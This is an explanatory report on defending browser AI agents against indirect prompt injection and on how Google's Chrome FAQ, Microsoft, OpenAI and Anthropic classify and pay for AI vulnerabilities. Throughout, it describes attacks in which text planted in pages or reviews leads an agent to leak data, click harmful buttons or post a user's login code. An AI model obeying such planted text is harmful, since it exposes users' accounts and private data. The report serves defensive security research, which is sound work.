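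An attacker can try to cause that error by adding a false statement that the summary comes entirely from the recipe page. Wang and colleagues tested this in 100 cases. Handwritten attempts hardly raised the violation rate, and attempts that another model had repeatedly improved raised it slightly. The attacker has to get the agent both to steal the data and to mislabel it, which is considerably harder than doing either alone. The violation rate still rose above zero, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

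SOPGuard also checks only what the agent writes into pages. It would probably catch a recipe page that supplied a new delivery address for the user's shop account, because the address would carry the recipe site's label. It would probably miss a forged click on a delete button, or the event registration that revealed a user's union membership, because neither involves typing text from another site.

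### Controlling the agent element by element

A defence that relies on origins can also fail because one page often contains material from several companies. When an advertiser's script adds a button to a news site's page, the browser gives the button the news site's origin. Chrome's frame check wouldn't hide the button, because it isn't in a frame. Iqbal, of Washington University in St. Louis, loaded the home pages of 1,270 websites in September 2026 and recorded which script had created or changed each element. On average, third parties had created or altered 22.7 per cent of a page's elements, while the browser's own attribution identified only 10 per cent.

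Iqbal's defence, INTACT, uses these records and web semantics, the rules about what each kind of element can do. A link can open a page and a form can send data, but a plain paragraph can do neither. INTACT first narrows the page to a relevant section. It then shows the model one element at a time, with the user's request and a short log of earlier actions, and the model decides whether the task needs that element. The model can propose an action only on the element it is looking at. Ordinary code then checks that the element supports the action, and requires the user's approval before acting on anything from a third party.

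Suppose a user asks the agent to open insurer A's quote on a comparison site, but insurer B's script has added a paragraph with an instruction for AI assistants to open insurer B's quote instead. An ordinary agent reads the whole page and might follow the instruction. INTACT's model may also be misled by the paragraph, but while reading it, the model can act only on that paragraph, which has nothing to click. When the model later reaches the link to insurer A, it no longer has the paragraph's text.

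To simulate an agent that an attacker had already taken over, Iqbal told the model to obey planted instructions and inserted one attack into each of 1,091 real pages. An ordinary planner, which read the whole page, followed the attack on 73.1 per cent of the pages. With INTACT, 12.8 per cent of the attacks led to a proposed action, which could at most produce a request for the user's consent. Because the model had been told to obey, the 73.1 per cent is not an estimate of how often real agents fail.

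Most of the attacks that got through used the attacker's own element, such as a "Continue" button that looked like a normal next step. In 546 attacks, the attacker asked the agent to copy text from elsewhere on the page into the attacker's field. The ordinary planner did so 345 times, and INTACT never did.

INTACT trusts whatever the site's own server delivers, which probably includes hotel reviews and Reddit comments. A hostile review still couldn't control other elements, but if it contained a link, the agent might click it without asking the user. Iqbal also excludes attacks that span several pages, such as the Comet attack, which crossed three sites.

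Two other research designs restrict what the model reads. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces untrusted parts of a page with placeholders such as "user comment", so the agent never sees what a stranger wrote. *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) hides content and also limits the agent's actions, and its labels can reduce an element's privileges but not increase them. Both designs depend on correct labels. Iqbal notes that a single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate against the masking defence from 0 to 6 per cent.

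### Confirmations, passwords and logged-out modes

CaMeL, SOPGuard, INTACT and Chrome all leave some decisions to the user. Parker describes three kinds of confirmation in Chrome. The agent needs permission before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical sites, which ordinary code identifies by comparing the address with a list. It also needs permission before it signs in with a password from Google Password Manager. Before a purchase, a message or another consequential step, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask the user or hand over the final step. This pause isn't guaranteed, because something first has to recognise that the step is consequential. Parker compares that recognition step to Google's other safety classifiers.

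The list of sensitive sites is reliable for the sites on it, but the check might not apply when a hostile page loads a bank's page in a frame, because the agent has not navigated to the bank's site. The Comet attack showed that an ordinary mailbox can also be as valuable to an attacker as a bank account.

Chrome's model has no direct access to stored passwords, so an attacker can't obtain them just by planting an instruction to reveal them. This doesn't protect accounts where the user is already logged in, or other secrets that appear on a page, such as the login code in the Comet attack.

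Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, recommends stricter limits based on experience of running a commercial browser agent. An agent that copies customer records into Salesforce should be able to reach only Salesforce and the system that holds the records. The code should also require confirmation before the agent clicks on anything containing a word such as "delete", "refund" or "transfer". A list of permitted sites is strong protection for a narrow job, though strangers may be able to post on those sites. The word filter is much weaker, because a delete button might say "Remove" or show only a picture of a bin.

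#### Approval fatigue

A confirmation helps only if the user reads it and recognises the problem. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Vardanyan, who founded the company behind the agent, also describes users who habitually approve requests without looking at them. That account draws on practical experience but isn't independent. CaMeL's designers raise the same concern. None of them measured how often people approve a harmful request from a browser agent, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

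Iqbal found that INTACT would have interrupted the user with a request in 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks, or about one in ten. If one task in 10,000 led to a harmful request, a user would see roughly 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, and most people would probably stop reading every request carefully. In 58 of the 112 tasks, the request concerned a cookie or privacy dialog, which many people already dismiss without reading.

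Whether users approve a request also depends on its content. "Send data from your bank to a recipe site?" is fairly easy to refuse. But a user trying to win LayerX's puzzle game might well approve copying text from GitHub, particularly if they weren't told that the text contained login credentials.

#### Working without the user's accounts

A logged-out mode, like the one OpenAI offered in Atlas, avoids most of these questions because the agent isn't signed in to the user's accounts. The bank-page attack would yield only a login page, and in the Comet attack the agent could not reach the user's account page or mailbox. This protection holds even if the model follows every planted instruction and the user approves every request.

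The agent can still give false answers and leak whatever the user has typed into the conversation. It might also be able to reach pages that a company shows to anyone on its internal network. The main drawback is that the agent can't do anything that requires an account, such as reading mail or reordering groceries.

### The cost in usefulness

The research designs reduce usefulness by very different amounts:

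| Defence | Effect on tasks | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL adapted to computer use (Foerster and colleagues) | Keeps at most 57% of the performance of leading models | Much longer plans |
| SOPGuard (Wang and colleagues) | No detectable change | 2.07 to 5.79% more time, and fees for extra model calls |
| INTACT (Iqbal) | Loses functionality on 3.7% of tasks | 34 times the planning time and 2.1 times the cost |

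These figures come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show which defence is better. Foerster and colleagues used OSWorld, a set of realistic tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. The 57 per cent is their best result. They measure the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, so a person who runs a task once may do worse. Isolation doesn't always make an agent less capable. Some smaller open-source models improved by up to 19 per cent with the new design, probably because a detailed plan helped them.

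SOPGuard appears to have little effect on task success or speed, but BrowserOS succeeded in only about 16 to 53 per cent of the tasks in the three general benchmarks, and a defence can't do much damage to tasks that already fail. The reported extra time may also exclude the time a real person would need to answer a pop-up. SOPGuard disrupts tasks less mainly because it lets the model read and plan as usual, but this also makes it depend more on the model's labels and the user's answers.

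INTACT's 3.7 per cent covers only tasks where the same model, used separately as a judge, rated the ordinary plan suitable and INTACT's plan unsuitable. The ratings were inconclusive for about a third of the plans, and Iqbal didn't run any of the plans. INTACT's plans contained every step of the ordinary plan in only 66 per cent of tasks, although many of the missing steps merely dismissed cookie dialogs. INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to produce a plan, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary planner. Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version.

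Averages also don't show which tasks a design rules out altogether. INTACT's planner can't compare values from different elements, so it can't find the cheapest room on a page of hotels. An agent that never sees strangers' comments can't summarise a hotel's reviews, and an agent without access to the user's accounts can't change an existing booking. People want a browser agent largely for jobs like these, so vendors have a strong reason to choose weaker protection.

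## How Chrome's documentation separates AI errors from vulnerabilities

None of the defences for a browser agent stops every attack, so the Chrome team has to decide which failures it will treat as vulnerabilities. Its rules are in the nine questions and answers of the "AI Features" section of the Chrome Security FAQ. Seven answers explain why something isn't a vulnerability in Chrome, or isn't one by itself. The other two describe attacks that Google wants people to report.

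### What happens to a security report

The FAQ matters because a report gets far more attention if it counts as a vulnerability. Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue* describes how the project handles reports from outside researchers:

1. The researcher submits the report through Google's Bughunters site, and only a few people can read it.
2. Someone on triage duty checks that the bug reproduces, rates its severity and assigns it to a developer.
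3. The developer writes a fix, and the security team decides whether to add it to versions that people already use.
4. A panel decides how much to pay the researcher.
5. When the fix reaches Chrome's stable version, the team gives the flaw a CVE number and lists it in the release notes.
6. The report normally becomes public 14 weeks after the developer marks the bug as fixed.

Developers may still fix a bug that falls outside the threat model, but they treat it as a "functional bug" and Google pays nothing for it. It also gets no CVE number, so a company that tracks Chrome's flaws by those numbers probably won't hear about it. Complaints about an AI feature's answers don't enter this process, and the Chromium project asks users to press the thumbs-down button or send feedback in the product instead.

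The team also has a practical reason to state its exclusions clearly. Researchers now use language models to look for bugs, and the Chromium project complains that the resulting reports can be long and describe flaws that are already fixed or don't exist. Google has banned accounts for sending several poor AI-generated reports. SecurityWeek reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, a separate programme, paused new submissions because of an influx of AI-assisted research. Clear exclusions save the experts time, but exclusions that are too broad could lead them to ignore a real attack.

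### The nine answers

Chromium begins the section with a general rule that Chrome "does not treat misleading, misaligned or unsafe model output as a vulnerability". If Gemini produces a made-up fact or offensive text, the product has a fault but not a security flaw.

A prompt that gets past Chrome's guardrails also doesn't count as a vulnerability, because the guardrails "do not form a security boundary". Google tries to keep the answers acceptable but doesn't guarantee it. Other prompts might reveal the system prompt (the instructions that developers put at the start of the context) or give access to services on Google's servers. The Chrome team doesn't count these as bugs in Chrome, though Google may accept them under its other reward programmes. Chrome's AI features also trust whatever the user types, says or pastes, even if someone tricked the user into pasting it.

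The Chrome team expects a page's text, images, frames and address to influence an answer. Control of the output is not a security issue "unless some further harm to a user can be demonstrated", so an attack through the address, such as HashJack, would need to do more than change an answer to count as one. Chrome may remove or give less weight to text that the user can't see, but failing to do so is not a vulnerability.

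A page might also get an AI feature to create a link that sends private data to an attacker if the user follows it. According to the FAQ, this adds no new attack surface, because web pages can already supply links and redirect the browser.

The team does want reports of indirect prompt injections that cause unintended actions or leak information, which "may be considered security issues". It also wants reports of page content that gets a script to run inside one of Chrome's AI features, since these features should make text harmless before displaying it. In both cases, it asks for a recording from a fresh session, which helps rule out an earlier conversation as the cause. It also asks for all the files from the demonstration, the model's version and, if possible, access to the Gemini session.

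The word "may" lets Google reject a report even if an injection made the agent do something the user hadn't asked for. The FAQ doesn't specify how serious the action has to be.

### Harm to the user as the test

Most of these answers depend on whether the attacker can harm the user. Control over the model's output isn't enough to count as a vulnerability. This is consistent with Chromium's guidelines, which require developers who add models to the browser to assume that attackers can control the output. Those developers learn nothing new from a report that shows only such control.

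Chromium's *Security for Agents* states the test more directly. It advises AI agents that search Chromium's code for bugs, and it isn't part of the bug bounty's rules. A valid report must describe both the harm to the user and the steps an attacker can take to cause it. Entering a crafted prompt to get misleading or harmful output is on the document's list of things that are never security bugs.

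According to the same document, one way to prove an attack between websites is to show that a hostile site can learn text from another site that would be visible only with the user's cookies. If instructions planted on a forum got Chrome's agent to post the user's bank balance there, that would seem to meet the requirement, even though no script had violated the same-origin policy.

The Chrome team applies similar reasoning to features that don't use AI. When a web page can misrepresent part of the browser's interface, the team generally considers this a security bug only if attackers are already using the trick, or if it could plausibly mislead a user into making a wrong security decision or taking an action with real security consequences. Tricking someone into downloading an unexpected file doesn't count, because the user makes the security decision when they run the file.

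Guardrails also have a precedent in the XSS Auditor, a filter in older versions of Chrome that tried to catch cross-site scripting on badly built websites. The Chrome team regarded it as a best-effort second line of defence, so they didn't treat ways around it as security bugs.

The table below applies the FAQ to six invented reports about Gemini in Chrome. The results are interpretations of the rules, not decisions by Google.

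| Report | Harm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of a hotel's page gives the wrong check-in time | A wrong answer, with no attacker | Not a vulnerability; the user can send feedback |
| Invisible text in a review makes the summary praise a bad hotel | A misleading answer | Not a vulnerability by itself |
| The user pastes a "useful prompt" from a forum, and Gemini sends private notes to a stranger | Stolen data | Not a vulnerability in Chrome, because the user entered the prompt |
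| A review makes Gemini write a link with the user's booking number in the address | Data leaks if the user clicks | Probably not a vulnerability |
| A review makes the agent open the user's mail and post a login code publicly without asking | A stolen login code | Probably a vulnerability |
| A review makes a script run inside the Gemini panel | The attacker may gain the panel's access to files and screenshots | A vulnerability |

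Harm to the user is not always enough to make an AI error a vulnerability. If a user pastes in a prompt that gives a stranger the user's notes, for example, the Chrome team treats the prompt as the user's own request.

The rules are less clear when a misleading answer leads to harm later. Suppose invisible text in a review puts a fraudster's phone number in the summary, and the user calls it and loses money. The general rule excludes misleading output, but the FAQ's answer on page content makes an exception for further harm. The rule on misleading interfaces would also support accepting a report of this, since the user acted on the false number and was harmed. Google would probably still reject the report, because the general rule is broad and any web page can display a false phone number without a model. This is one of the easiest ways to harm someone through a summary, and a clearer FAQ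 would settle whether it counts.

Reports about language models are also hard to check because the same attack may work only some of the time. If an attack succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts and a triager tries it five times, there is about a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) that every attempt fails. The recording can show that the attack worked at least once. But the FAQ gives no minimum success rate, so researchers can't tell whether Google would accept a report of an attack that rarely works. Such an attack could still harm many people if enough of them opened the page.

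### Prompts that the user pastes

The rule on pasted text is reasonable because people often copy prompts from colleagues, websites and their own notes, and a browser can't easily tell which ones they have thought about. Treating all pasted text as hostile would make the assistant less useful. An attack through pasted text also depends more on the user's cooperation than one through instructions planted in a page.

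Chrome already has a comparable rule for scripts. The Chrome team doesn't consider it cross-site scripting when users run a script on a page by typing it into the address bar or the developer tools. Chrome tries to stop people from pasting scripts into the address bar, because attackers can talk them into it, but Chromium's documentation describes this as an attempt to limit the problem, not a guarantee.

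The comparison works less well when someone pastes material for the assistant to work on. A person who pastes a hotel review into Gemini for translation has no reason to think the text could make Gemini send an email. If Gemini read the review on the page and then sent the email, Google might accept a report. If the user had pasted the review, the rule would exclude the report, even though the attacker, the text and the harm would be the same.

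The rule therefore seems reasonable for prompts that people paste for the assistant to follow, but too broad for text that they want translated or summarised. Chrome can't reliably distinguish the two, so asking users to confirm before the email is sent would probably protect them better than changing the definition.

### Text that the user can't see

Chromium defends its rule on invisible text by arguing that no browser can detect or remove such text in every case. The argument is convincing because websites also hide text for ordinary reasons, such as menus that open on a click and descriptions for blind users. Attackers can also make text hard to see without making it technically invisible, for example with pale grey letters on a white background. Visible instructions can work too, as Unit 42's collection from the live web suggests, so even a perfect filter for hidden text would leave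 much of the problem unsolved.

The best objection is that hidden text keeps the user from noticing the attack. Someone watching an agent work can see a suspicious comment on the page, but not one in white letters on a white background. Google can't promise to remove all hidden text, but it could promise to remove some kinds, such as text with a font size of zero. The Chrome team already makes a similarly limited promise for Safe Browsing, where it commits to showing the warning for listed sites but not to keeping the list complete.

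A narrower promise would give researchers a definite standard to test, though it would probably prevent few attacks. The current rule does users little harm in the meantime, because people can still report hidden text that causes a harmful action.

### Links that leak data

The Chrome team's position on leaking links is harder to defend. The best argument for it is that, according to Chromium, Chrome limits which navigations are possible and requires a user action before following a link that could leak information. This makes large-scale theft harder, which is why Aim Labs used an image rather than a link in EchoLeak.

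But a link written by an AI feature could contain anything in the model's context, including text from another tab, whereas an attacker's own page can only put data it already has into a link. Because an attack surface includes the ways data can leave, a feature that writes private data into links seems to add to it. Requiring the user to click is also weak protection if the link appears to lead to an ordinary booking page and the data is in a scrambled part of the address.

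Chrome's agent checks that any address the model generates is known and public. If Chrome also applies this check to the links in Gemini's answers, most of these attacks will fail, but Parker describes the check only for pages the agent opens itself.

The FAQ's source text adds to the confusion because the label it uses for web links to this question is "AI-leaky-urls-can-be-reported", while the answer suggests the opposite. Chromium may have changed the answer while drafting it and kept the old label. A researcher who finds a leaky URL would probably do better to show the data arriving at a test server and report the attack as a leak, a category the team accepts.

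### When the section appeared and how it has changed

The AI section probably went live in the last week of August 2025. Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome* reports that the change appeared in Chromium's code review system and had reached the public FAQ. The article mentions an archived copy of the FAQ from late August that lacks the section. The news site dev.ua repeated the story, and the article's web address contains a number that, if it is a timestamp, corresponds to 27 August 2025.

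The section's wording was the same on 4 December 2025 and 30 August 2026, although Chromium revised other parts of the FAQ in between. By June 2026, for example, Chromium had added answers about certain memory errors and bugs in test programs. In March, Chromium accepted reports through a form as well as Bughunters, but by August it had deprecated direct submission to its issue tracker.

Chrome's AI features changed much more over the same period. Parker described the security design for the browser agent on 8 December, and Google released Auto Browse in late January. The FAQ's introduction still lists Gemini Live, a writing aid, assistants for web developers, and models that block notifications or speed up page loading, but it doesn't mention an agent that clicks and types.

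The FAQ doesn't fully match Google's other documents. According to the FAQ, frames within a page are expected to influence an answer, whereas Agent Origin Sets are supposed to stop Gemini from reading frames from unrelated origins. If Gemini read such a frame, a researcher couldn't tell from the FAQ whether this was expected behaviour or a failure of the newer protection. The FAQ also refers some problems with Google's servers to the company's abuse programme, but Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* explains that AI problems moved from that programme to a dedicated one during 2025.

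#### Two corrections to Windows Report

Windows Report gets the main distinction broadly right but misreads the FAQ's answer about scripts. It says Google may consider it a security risk if the AI helps users write code with a flaw such as cross-site scripting, and dev.ua repeats the claim. The FAQ question is about page content that causes cross-site scripting "in the context of a Chrome AI feature". Its label in the Chromium source is "AI-xss-in-glic-window", where "glic" means Gemini in Chrome. The danger is that an attacker's script runs inside Chrome's own AI panel. Insecure code that Gemini wrote for someone's website would probably count as bad output under the FAQ's general rule.

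Windows Report also describes the section as the first dedicated security rules that Google has published for AI in its browser, but this is uncertain. Chromium's guidelines for large models were public by 1 October 2025, about five weeks after the FAQ section probably appeared, and may have been published earlier. Those guidelines are meant to help Chrome's developers build AI features safely, while the FAQ section covers which failures outsiders should report. Even if the guidelines came first, the section may have been the first such rules for people reporting bugs.

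### What Google pays for attacks on Chrome's agent

In March 2025, before the FAQ had an AI section, Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* allowed any security bug in Chrome to be considered for a reward, so a memory flaw in an AI component could qualify like any other. It was less obvious how Google would treat an attack that used only planted text.

Parker announced clearer terms in December, with payments of up to $20,000 for attacks that breach the security boundaries of Chrome's agent. The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025) lists three kinds of breach:

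- The agent carries out a harmful action without asking for confirmation.
- The attacker obtains sensitive data without the user having an effective opportunity to approve or refuse.
- The attack gets past a mitigation that should have stopped it.

These terms are more specific than the FAQ's "may be considered". They also commit Google to enforcing the requirement for user approval, but not the guardrails on the model's answers. The resignation-letter attack in OpenAI's demonstration would be a good candidate for a reward if it worked on Chrome's agent and no confirmation appeared.

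The word "effective" could matter a lot. The FAQ has a similar rule for Chrome's permission prompts, and asks for reports of any prompt that a user could accept by accident, such as by holding down the Enter key. In LayerX's game, a request to copy text, with no mention of the login credentials, would give the user an opportunity to refuse, but hardly an effective one. Google would have to decide whether such a request is adequate, and approval fatigue makes that harder.

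A gap in Chrome's defences is different from a bypassed mitigation, which has its own category. Chromium doesn't count a missing layer of protection as a security bug, and the FAQ excludes failures to remove invisible text. A researcher probably needs an attack that succeeds because a protection failed, not just a page that Chrome's classifier overlooks.

Flaws in Google's AI services outside Chrome may come under the company's separate AI bounty. According to SecurityWeek, that programme pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in Google's most important products, and up to $15,000 for those that steal sensitive data from them. The $20,000 maximum matches the one Parker announced for Chrome's agent.

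In a 2026 statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google announced cuts to some payments for individual Chrome and Android bugs but said it expected to pay more in total than in 2025. SecurityWeek reports that the 2025 total was a record $17.1 million. The $20,000 maximum for attacks on the agent predates these cuts and may have changed.

Google still pays up to $250,000 for a full chain of exploits against Chrome, more than twelve times the maximum announced for the agent. The difference is understandable, because such a chain can give an attacker control of the computer and is much harder to build. But planted text that makes the agent read a user's mail could harm that user about as much, and a researcher who can find either kind of flaw has a financial reason to look for memory errors instead.

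Google doesn't appear to have announced a payment for an indirect prompt injection in Chrome. It did treat the flaw that Unit 42 found in the Gemini panel as a vulnerability, with a CVE number and a fix. But that attack used a browser extension and didn't involve the model, so it gives little indication of how Google decides cases where a page's text misleads the agent.

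## How other vendors and public bodies classify AI vulnerabilities

Other companies also decline to treat every bad answer as a security flaw, but not all of them use Chrome's criteria. Microsoft publishes a severity classification for AI systems, and its *Copilot Bounty Program* pays for reports of flaws in its assistant, including Copilot Mode in Edge. OpenAI has had a security bounty since 2023 and added a safety bounty in March 2026 for harm that doesn't fit the usual definition of a vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic handles conventional flaws separately from jailbreaks, which come under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

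| Programme | What counts | What is excluded | Proof required | Top payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Chrome's agent | Harmful actions or data leaks that the user had no effective chance to refuse | Misleading output, ways around guardrails | A recording from a fresh session and all the files | $20,000, as announced in December 2025 |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Prompt injection that steals another user's data or acts for them | Injections that affect only the attacker, leaked system prompts, harmful content | Reproduction on the latest version, with the conversation's ID | $8,000 for manipulating a model's response, $30,000 overall |
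| OpenAI, safety bounty | Third-party text that hijacks a user's agent | Jailbreaks | Success in at least 50% of attempts | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, security bounty | Conventional security flaws | Content of the model's answers | For model output, a further security effect that OpenAI can verify (2023 terms) | $100,000 |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that work only for particular requests | A technique that works reliably whatever the request | $25,000 in an earlier round |

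Brave, Perplexity and Apple may have comparable rules, as may Mozilla for Firefox, but the table doesn't cover them.

### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft (2023) originally added three AI categories to the scale its engineers use to rate vulnerabilities, and two remain. Inference manipulation covers attacks that change a model's response to a particular request, including prompt injection. Inferential information disclosure covers attacks that use a model to work out private information, such as its training data or another user's input.

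Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains and how much the victim has to do. The rating is "critical" if the attack can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without any interaction, and "important" if the victim has to click at least once. An injection that only changes the model's answer gets neither rating.

On this scale, a link that leaks private data when the user clicks it would probably be rated "important". The Chrome team holds that such links add no new attack surface. Microsoft's approach seems better because it treats the click as making the theft harder but still counts the theft.

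What Microsoft regards as user interaction is less clear. EchoLeak worked only after an employee had asked Copilot a question, yet Microsoft scored it as needing no user interaction. If ordinary use of an assistant doesn't count as interaction, the Comet attack would also be critical on Microsoft's scale, since the user only pressed a button to summarise a page.

Microsoft accepts most reports about harmful content, such as weapons instructions or false information meant to deceive people, through the same portal as security reports. It decides whether each report is in scope but gives it no severity rating, and reports of content issues typically receive no payment from the Copilot bounty. Someone who managed to plant a fraudster's phone number in Copilot's summaries could therefore report it there, but would probably not be paid.

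Microsoft pays more for conventional flaws. Code injection can earn $30,000, while a critical case of inference manipulation earns at most $8,000. A researcher might earn up to $12,000 if Microsoft also classed the attack as information disclosure, because a report that qualifies for several awards receives the highest. Microsoft may also pay nothing for categories of flaw where it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Prompt injection could easily fit that description, since nobody has a complete fix for it.

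Microsoft ran a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that EchoLeak affected, for only a month in early 2026, and limited it to participants in a live hacking event. But reports outside a programme's scope can still qualify for a general award, and Microsoft has been widening what it pays for. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in a year, after adopting a policy called "In Scope By Default".

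### Prompt injection and jailbreaks at OpenAI and Anthropic

When OpenAI launched its security bounty in 2023, it excluded the content of a model's answers unless that content had a further security effect that OpenAI could verify directly. The company's reason, quoted by TechTarget, was that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs". A developer can't stop a model from following instructions in a hotel review by correcting one faulty line of code. In 2024 OpenAI was still directing researchers to report such problems through a feedback form.

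OpenAI's safety bounty changed this for agents by covering third-party text that gets a victim's agent to do something harmful or leak sensitive information, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks, though it sometimes runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

A minimum success rate gives researchers a definite standard, which Chrome's FAQ lacks, but 50 per cent is high. The handwritten attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on Atlas leaked data in 66 per cent of runs, so on average they would have qualified. An attack that hijacked one agent in five would not qualify, even though an attacker who planted it on a busy page might reach thousands of people. Results near the threshold also depend on luck, since an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50 per cent will fall short in about 38 per cent of ten-attempt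 tests. A lower threshold, tested over more attempts, would probably match the danger better.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500, and only for consistently reproducible, high-severity problems submitted with recommended fixes. The maximum for conventional flaws is $100,000. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reported the increase from $20,000, and DIGIT gave the same maximum when the safety bounty opened.

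Anthropic pays for some of the jailbreaks that OpenAI's public programme excludes. It wants universal jailbreaks, which reliably get forbidden answers from Claude whatever the request. They must also get past its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant mainly to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in an earlier round, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Paying for these jailbreaks makes sense because someone who gets weapons advice from Claude could endanger strangers, whereas a person who gets past the guardrails in Chrome mostly affects their own session.

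Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers conventional technical vulnerabilities in its websites and applications, such as cross-site scripting. In May 2026 Anthropic moved these reports into its bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programs for many companies. Koi Security had already reported ShadowPrompt through HackerOne, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. ShadowPrompt was relatively easy to classify because the flaw was in ordinary code.

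### Replies to the Washington disclosure

At least 60 days before publication, Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings on the same-origin policy to the seven companies whose browser agents they had tested. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and sent replies the researchers considered thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection. Anthropic, Perplexity and Mozilla hadn't replied when the researchers finished the paper.

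Two later accounts differ from this. The Roesner and Kohlbrenner project page lists Firefox both as having declined and as never having replied. According to the University of Washington's news item, Perplexity declined and Firefox didn't respond. Most likely, Perplexity declined after the researchers had finished the paper, and one "Firefox" on the project page should read "Perplexity".

The companies' replies don't closely match the risks. Of the four companies whose products met the conditions for the attack on a bank's page, only Google engaged. Brave and Microsoft faced less risk because their agents couldn't type into pages at the time. Mozilla may have seen nothing to fix, since Firefox gave the model so little access.

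Existing contacts may have helped too. Microsoft had supported the research with gifts, and the paper thanks Charlie Reis, who co-wrote the main research paper on Chrome's site isolation. Replies from seven companies are too few to show that one set of bounty rules leads to better behaviour than another.

### Whether a report needs a full working attack

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for declining. A report without a realistic injection describes what could happen if the model's training failed, and that training is one of the product's defences. Companies also receive many speculative reports, and asking for a working attack is a quick way to find the ones that matter. When LayerX sent OpenAI a working attack on Atlas in October 2025, OpenAI fixed it.

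By contrast, Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that the missing separation between sites is itself a flaw. They chose not to develop sophisticated injections because other researchers had already demonstrated many, and they wanted to know what a successful injection could reach. In their view, when an agent reads across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to planted text.

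One of the 2026 flaws in the code for Gemini in Chrome received a CVE number even though an attacker could exploit it only after taking over a renderer. A company could likewise assess what an agent could do if an attacker controlled the model's output. Chromium's guidelines already instruct developers to assume such control.

OpenAI could also have supplied the missing part itself, because it had trained a model to write injections against Atlas. Requiring a specific working injection can lead the company to fix the wrong thing. If it trains its model to refuse that injection and closes the report, the agent can still read the bank's frame, and the next injection may work.

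It is probably better to accept both kinds of report and pay more for a complete attack. OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened after the Washington team made its report, accepts only one kind because it requires text that hijacks the agent. Even a complete attack doesn't guarantee a response. LayerX says Perplexity closed or ignored its report of a working attack on Comet.

### CVE numbers for flaws on a server

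A CVE number lets a company check whether it uses an affected version and has installed the fix. AI features often run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can fix a flaw for everyone at once. Vendors traditionally gave such flaws no number, because customers had nothing to install. In June 2024 Microsoft began issuing numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services, and EchoLeak received one although customers didn't have to do anything. The number is still useful to customers, who can learn from it that their data was at risk before the repair.

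A weakness in the model itself is harder to record. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. If retraining reduces an attack's success rate from 30 per cent to 2 per cent, a catalogue entry that lists the new model as "fixed" is wrong, but one that lists it as "affected" doesn't show how much the rate has fallen.

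It is also unclear how many CVE numbers to assign. The CVE programme generally gives separate numbers to flaws that a vendor can fix separately. Instructions in a hotel review and instructions in an email may exploit the same tendency of the model, in which case the vendor can't fix them separately. Flaws in the ordinary software around a model, such as the link filter that EchoLeak got past, are easier to number.

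### CVSS scores for attacks that sometimes fail

Most CVE entries come with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score has no place for an attack success rate. In version 3.1, the part that measures how easy the flaw is to exploit is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV (attack vector) depends on how close the attacker has to be and is highest for attacks over a network. AC (attack complexity) is either 0.77, if the attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly, or 0.44, if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. PR depends on the privileges the attacker needs, and UI on whether another person has to take part.

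An injection that works 95 per cent of the time presumably counts as low complexity and one that works 1 per cent of the time as high, but the standard sets no boundary between them. Microsoft's score of 9.3 for EchoLeak, which is "critical", assumes low complexity. Changing only that value to high lowers the score to 7.5, which is "high".

CVSS version 4.0 adds a value for attacks that the attacker may need to launch several times against one target. This fits prompt injection better, but the scorer still has only two values to choose from. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has tried to adapt older methods to AI with its *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, which focuses on language models and cloud services.

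Under any scoring system, a vendor could publish an attack's success rate next to its score. If the vendor reported that an attack worked in 12 of 40 fresh sessions with a named version of the model, readers could judge the danger, and another researcher could repeat the test after the repair.

### OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST

OWASP, MITRE and NIST classify attacks and weaknesses but do not decide which ones a vendor has to fix. The 2025 edition of OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* is mainly a checklist for developers. Prompt injection comes first, but the list also covers weaknesses that let an injection do harm. "Improper output handling" would include a panel that inserts a model's answer into a page as raw HTML. "Excessive agency" means giving a model more tools or permissions than its task requires. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for agents, with goal hijacking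 first.

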